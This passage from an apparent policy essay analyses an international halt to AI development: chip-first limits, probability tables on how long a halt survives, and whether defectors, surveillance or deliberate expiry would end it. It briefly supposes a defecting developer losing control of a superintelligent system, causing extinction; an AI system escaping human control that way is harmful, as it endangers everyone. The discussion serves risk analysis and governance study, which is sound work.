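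Governments could also slow different parts of AI development at different times. Forethought prefers to limit chips first, partly because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments that later wanted more computing power could build more data centers. If they built the data centers first and then found that inspections did not work, they would have to destroy equipment that much of the economy depended on. Forethought concedes that improved algorithms are more likely than chips to leak to secret projects, and that systems made stronger by adding chips may be easier to understand.

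### The chance that a halt lasts

A halt with a constant 1 percent chance of breaking down each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.99^100) and about a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a millennium (0.99^1,000). Even a very reliable halt therefore looks temporary on the scale of human history.

An annual failure risk of 1 percent is optimistic compared with the record of arms control. Past agreements between Washington and Moscow suggest a risk of 4 percent a year, which would give a halt less than a 2 percent chance of lasting a century. The risk could also change over time, rising as costs fall and more actors become able to defect, or falling as inspectors gain experience and people come to see the halt as normal.

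| Yearly chance of breakdown, starting at 1 percent | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 61% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| Doubles every 20 years | 26% | 0.01% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Halves every 50 years | 70% | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| Falls toward 0.1 percent, closing half the gap every 50 years | 69% | 55% | 19% | 0.002% |

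Even at the slower pace a ban might produce (1.43× a year), the cost of training a given system would fall about a thousandfold in 20 years. Assuming that the risk doubles every 20 years is therefore less extreme than it may sound, because it only means that each thousandfold fall in cost doubles the risk.

The halving case gives a very different result because the later risks become so small. As a close approximation,

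chance of lasting = e^(−sum of all the yearly chances).

If the yearly chance of the halt breaking down halves every 50 years, the chances for all years add up to about 0.73, and the halt has a 48 percent chance of lasting forever. If the yearly chance stops falling at any level above zero, the sum grows without limit and the halt will almost certainly break down eventually.

Estimates for Plan A suggest that the risk falls at first. One of its authors puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or is badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40 percent. Combined with the 48 percent within ten years that Friedman reports, this implies an annual risk of 8 to 10 percent in the first five years and 3 to 4 percent in the next five. Agreements that survive their early disputes may be sturdier. But these are rough judgments about a single decade, so they cannot show whether the risk would keep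 falling for centuries.

Uncertainty about the risk also makes a very long halt more likely than the simple calculation implies. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the yearly risk of the halt ending is 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the halt is extremely stable, with a yearly risk of 0.01 percent. The average risk is still about 0.9 percent, but the chance of the halt lasting a millennium rises from 0.004 percent to 9 percent, almost all of it from the stable case. The likelihood of near-permanent stagnation therefore depends less on the average risk than on whether an extremely stable halt is possible.

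A breakdown might not end the halt for good, either, because governments could stop the defector and restore the agreement. If they managed this half the time, a 1 percent yearly risk of breakdown would mean a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a lasting restart, and the halt would have a 61 percent chance of lasting a century.

### The argument that stagnation limits itself

These calculations support a possible answer to the fear of permanent stagnation. A halt has to hold every year, because a single successful defection can end it. As long as the yearly risk of such a defection does not shrink toward zero, someone will eventually develop advanced AI and end the stagnation.

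This argument is relevant mainly to worries about the very long future and is little comfort to people alive today. They have an average of 40 years left, which implies a yearly death rate of about 2.5 percent. If the halt has a 1 percent chance of ending each year, a typical person has only a 29 percent chance (1 ÷ 3.5) of living to see it end.

Even for them, the answer has a serious weakness, because the people who end the halt may be the worst ones to develop superintelligence. A defector must be willing to break the law, deceive others and ignore their fears. Governments and companies that take the danger seriously are more likely to keep to the halt, so they would have less influence over how it ended. If the defector then lost control of its system, humanity would go extinct instead of stagnating.

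Whether this makes the halt a mistake depends on how dangerous it would be to race now. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI race today has a 30 percent chance of ending in extinction. After a halt, the chance is 10 percent if governments lift it in an orderly way and 40 percent if it ends in any other way. The halt then reduces the danger only if the chance of an orderly ending is above one in three. If that chance is 40 percent, as in the earlier example, the overall risk of extinction is 28 percent, slightly lower than from racing now, but it rises to 40 percent if an orderly ending is impossible.

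A supporter of a permanent ban could dispute the figure for a disorderly ending. If researchers used the halt to discover how to build a safe superintelligence, a later race could be safer than one today, because even a reckless defector would not want to lose control and might adopt their methods. This is most plausible if the safe methods are easy to copy and need few resources. A defector who fears discovery will be tempted to skip methods that are slow or need many resources.

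### When a halt could last anyway

Oppression could make the yearly risk of a restart very low. Bostrom notes that a tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, and that enforcement might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. A government that watched everyone could stop small groups, and a single world government would have no rival states to fear. The measures that make a disastrous restart less likely would therefore make permanent stagnation more likely. Such a regime might still fall, as human institutions do, but existing surveillance AI could help it last much longer than past tyrannies.

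A declining civilization could also keep a halt in place by accident. If the population shrank, trade broke down and chip factories closed, people might be unable to build advanced AI even after enforcement had ended. Recovery would bring the danger back, perhaps after people had forgotten why they wanted the halt. The stagnation would be permanent only if civilization never recovered, in which case the halt would no longer be the cause.

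Governments might instead lift the halt on purpose, which would be the best way for the argument's prediction to fail. But they might also keep postponing the decision, finding a reason to wait a little longer each time the planned date arrived. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who wants to swim but keeps putting off the plunge into cold water. This could happen even if officials were consistent, because healthy, middle-aged officials might prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new generation would have the same reason to wait.

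Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, since someone would eventually refuse to wait. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with broad control over timing. A halt strong enough to prevent defection would probably need such a body, so its founders would have to give it a reason to finish its work. They could make the halt expire on a set date unless governments vote to renew it, and require a public report on what further waiting would achieve. An expiry date would make an orderly ending more likely, but every potential defector would also know when to be ready.
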